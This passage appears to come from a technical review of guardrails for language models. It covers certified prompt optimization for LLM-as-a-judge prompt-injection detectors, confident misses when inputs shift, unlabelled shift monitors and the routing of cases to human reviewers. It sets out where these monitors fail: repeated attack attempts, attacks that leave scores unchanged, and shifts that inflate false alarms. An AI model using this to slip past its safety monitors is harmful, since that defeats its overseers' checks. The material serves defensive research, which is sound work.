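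### Choosing instructions when there is no score

Many commercial models return only a verdict, so an operator has no score to threshold but can still change the model's instructions. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) searched for the system prompt that let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a limit.

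The simpler method, CPS, has a language model write 20 prompts and tests each on labelled attacks that were not used to write them. It then calculates the highest plausible miss rate for each prompt, using a stricter standard of proof because testing 20 prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Among the prompts that qualify, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs.

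The other method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites the prompt. If a prompt misses too many attacks, the rewriter receives some of those attacks, and if a prompt qualifies, the rewriter receives harmless inputs that the prompt wrongly blocked. These examples come from training data that is separate from the certification data. The search gets only restricted feedback from the certification data, since it could otherwise fit that data by chance and invalidate the guarantee.

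CRISP found a qualifying prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while CPS found one in eight. The table shows CRISP's results with GPT-5.4-mini on attacks hidden in documents and other outside material. The d′ and c values are calculated from the two rates.

| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 93% | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Limit of 30% | 18% | 89% | 2.1 | 0.16 |
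| Limit of 20% | 14% | 85% | 2.1 | −0.02 |
| Limit of 10% | 1% | 78% | 3.1 | −0.78 |

The criterion fell and d′ rose as the limit tightened. A new prompt can tell the model what to look for, so rewriting the prompt changes the detector as well as its threshold. The certificate only checks the result, and it can't produce a good prompt if the model can't recognise the attacks. The last d′ is uncertain because it is based on about three missed attacks out of 294.

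Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random divisions of the data, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the miss rate limited to 20 per cent, CRISP found a qualifying prompt in 49 divisions. All 49 prompts stayed within the limit on new test data, with an average miss rate of 9 per cent. That margin protects against chance variation in the certification data, but the prompts probably also blocked more harmless inputs than the limit required.

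These limits are lax for security work, and they apply to single attempts. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 22 times would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The prompt certified at 10 per cent did much better than that in a small test with 30 attacks. It missed no more than 7 per cent of them even when the attacker could try up to 100 variants of each, although the certificate does not guarantee this result.

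### When the inputs change

All these methods can fail if attacks or harmless inputs start to look different. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged about 1 per cent of harmless prompts in one collection, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of input. Miss rates ranged from 1 to 97 per cent, depending on the detector and the type of attack. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of no more than 1 per cent.

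The usual calibration check, which covers all inputs together, can overlook large errors on attacks. One detector had a calibration error of 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over attacks alone. The overall error was low because harmless inputs greatly outnumbered attacks. An operator should therefore check calibration on attacks separately.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor meant to detect change without labels, which often arrive late for new inputs. The monitor compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if that gap is bigger than nearly all those seen in streams with no change.

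Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrasing requests and mixing English with other languages. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor succeeded in 694 tests (87 per cent), raising an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without it. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The monitor detected every change, and all 106 failures were false alarms.

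The task was easier than most real monitoring, because nearly all the changed prompts were harmful and they replaced the harmless ones all at once. In a simulation with one classifier, changed prompts had to make up about 20 per cent of the stream before the monitor detected them at least 80 per cent of the time. An attack that the classifier misses may also cause no detectable change in its scores. On a set of 22 attacks that one classifier had rated safe, the monitor failed in 38 of 40 runs.

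The monitor's own alarm threshold can also be misplaced. When Leong added harmless code, creative writing and long conversations to the traffic, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6 per cent.

After detecting a change, the operator still has to adapt the classifier. Leong tried to do this automatically by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new inputs. The method was meant to produce a set of possible labels that included the correct one about 90 per cent of the time. For Llama Guard, the set included the correct label 89 per cent of the time before a switch to paraphrased harmful prompts and 17.5 per cent afterwards, and reweighting raised that by only 1.5 points. For three of the four classifiers, the method rated all the old examples as equally unlike the new inputs,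 so it had no basis for weighting them differently. The formula above is enough if only the base rate has changed, but the operator needs fresh labels if the inputs themselves look different.

### Asking, looking further or handing over

Besides flagging or passing an input, a system can ask the user to confirm their identity, gather more evidence or send the case to a person. If a reviewer is always right and each review adds a loss of r, the expected loss is lowest when the system passes inputs with p below r / C_miss, flags those with p above 1 − r / C_FA, and sends the rest for review.

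Lan and colleagues used illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. With these costs, an ideal reviewer should see every input that has between a 0.5 and 50 per cent probability of being an attack. If the reviewer misses a fifth of attacks, the range shrinks to between about 0.6 and 2.4 per cent, because blocking a suspicious input becomes safer than relying on the reviewer to catch it.

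In the experiment, the reviewer was GPT-5.5, with a threshold so low that it flagged 98.6 per cent of harmless prompts in calibration. To miss no more than 1 per cent of attacks, the combined systems had to send it about 92 per cent of all inputs, and they then blocked 41 to 46 per cent of the harmless ones. With the costs above, this came to 1.35 to 1.39 units per input. Blocking every input without review would have cost only 0.12, because 88 per cent of the test prompts were attacks. Blocking everything would be absurd in ordinary traffic, but the comparison shows that meeting a limit on misses can be a poor use of reviewers.

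Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. They estimated that a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so a review should be worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 64 per cent. But their cost formula adds the harm of each missed error and also subtracts the same harm for each error a reviewer catches. This counts the harm twice and lowers the break-even point to 32 per cent.

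Their system also lets the language model answer that the evidence is inconclusive or the policy is unclear. Inconclusive cases go to senior reviewers, while unclear policies prompt a change to the guidelines. For a doubtful login, a security agent might get more evidence by sending a code to the user's phone. Suppose 98 per cent of staff can enter the code but only 10 per cent of thieves can. A login with a 5 per cent chance of being hostile then drops to about 0.5 per cent if the user enters the code, and rises to about 70 per cent if they don't. Unlike moving a threshold, this check adds information, so it can improve how well the whole system tells thieves from staff. AIDA's rule requiring stronger evidence before an alert can be closed serves a similar purpose.

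Reviewers' time limits how many cases a system can refer to them. An analyst who spends five minutes on each case can handle 96 in an eight-hour shift, so three analysts can handle 288. If a million events a day produce 5,000 uncertain cases, the team can review fewer than 6 per cent of those cases. The operator then has to choose the cases where review would prevent the most expected harm, and decide whether the rest pass or stay blocked.

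Even a large team of reviewers helps little if the detector's confidence doesn't indicate where it is wrong. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of all items to reviewers. The error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3 to 8.4 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32 to 24.7 per cent for OLMo-2-7B, although OLMo's calibration error was lower. The confident misses that Biswas found would never reach a reviewer under this rule. To find them, an operator has to reserve some reviewer time for a random sample of the inputs the system passed.
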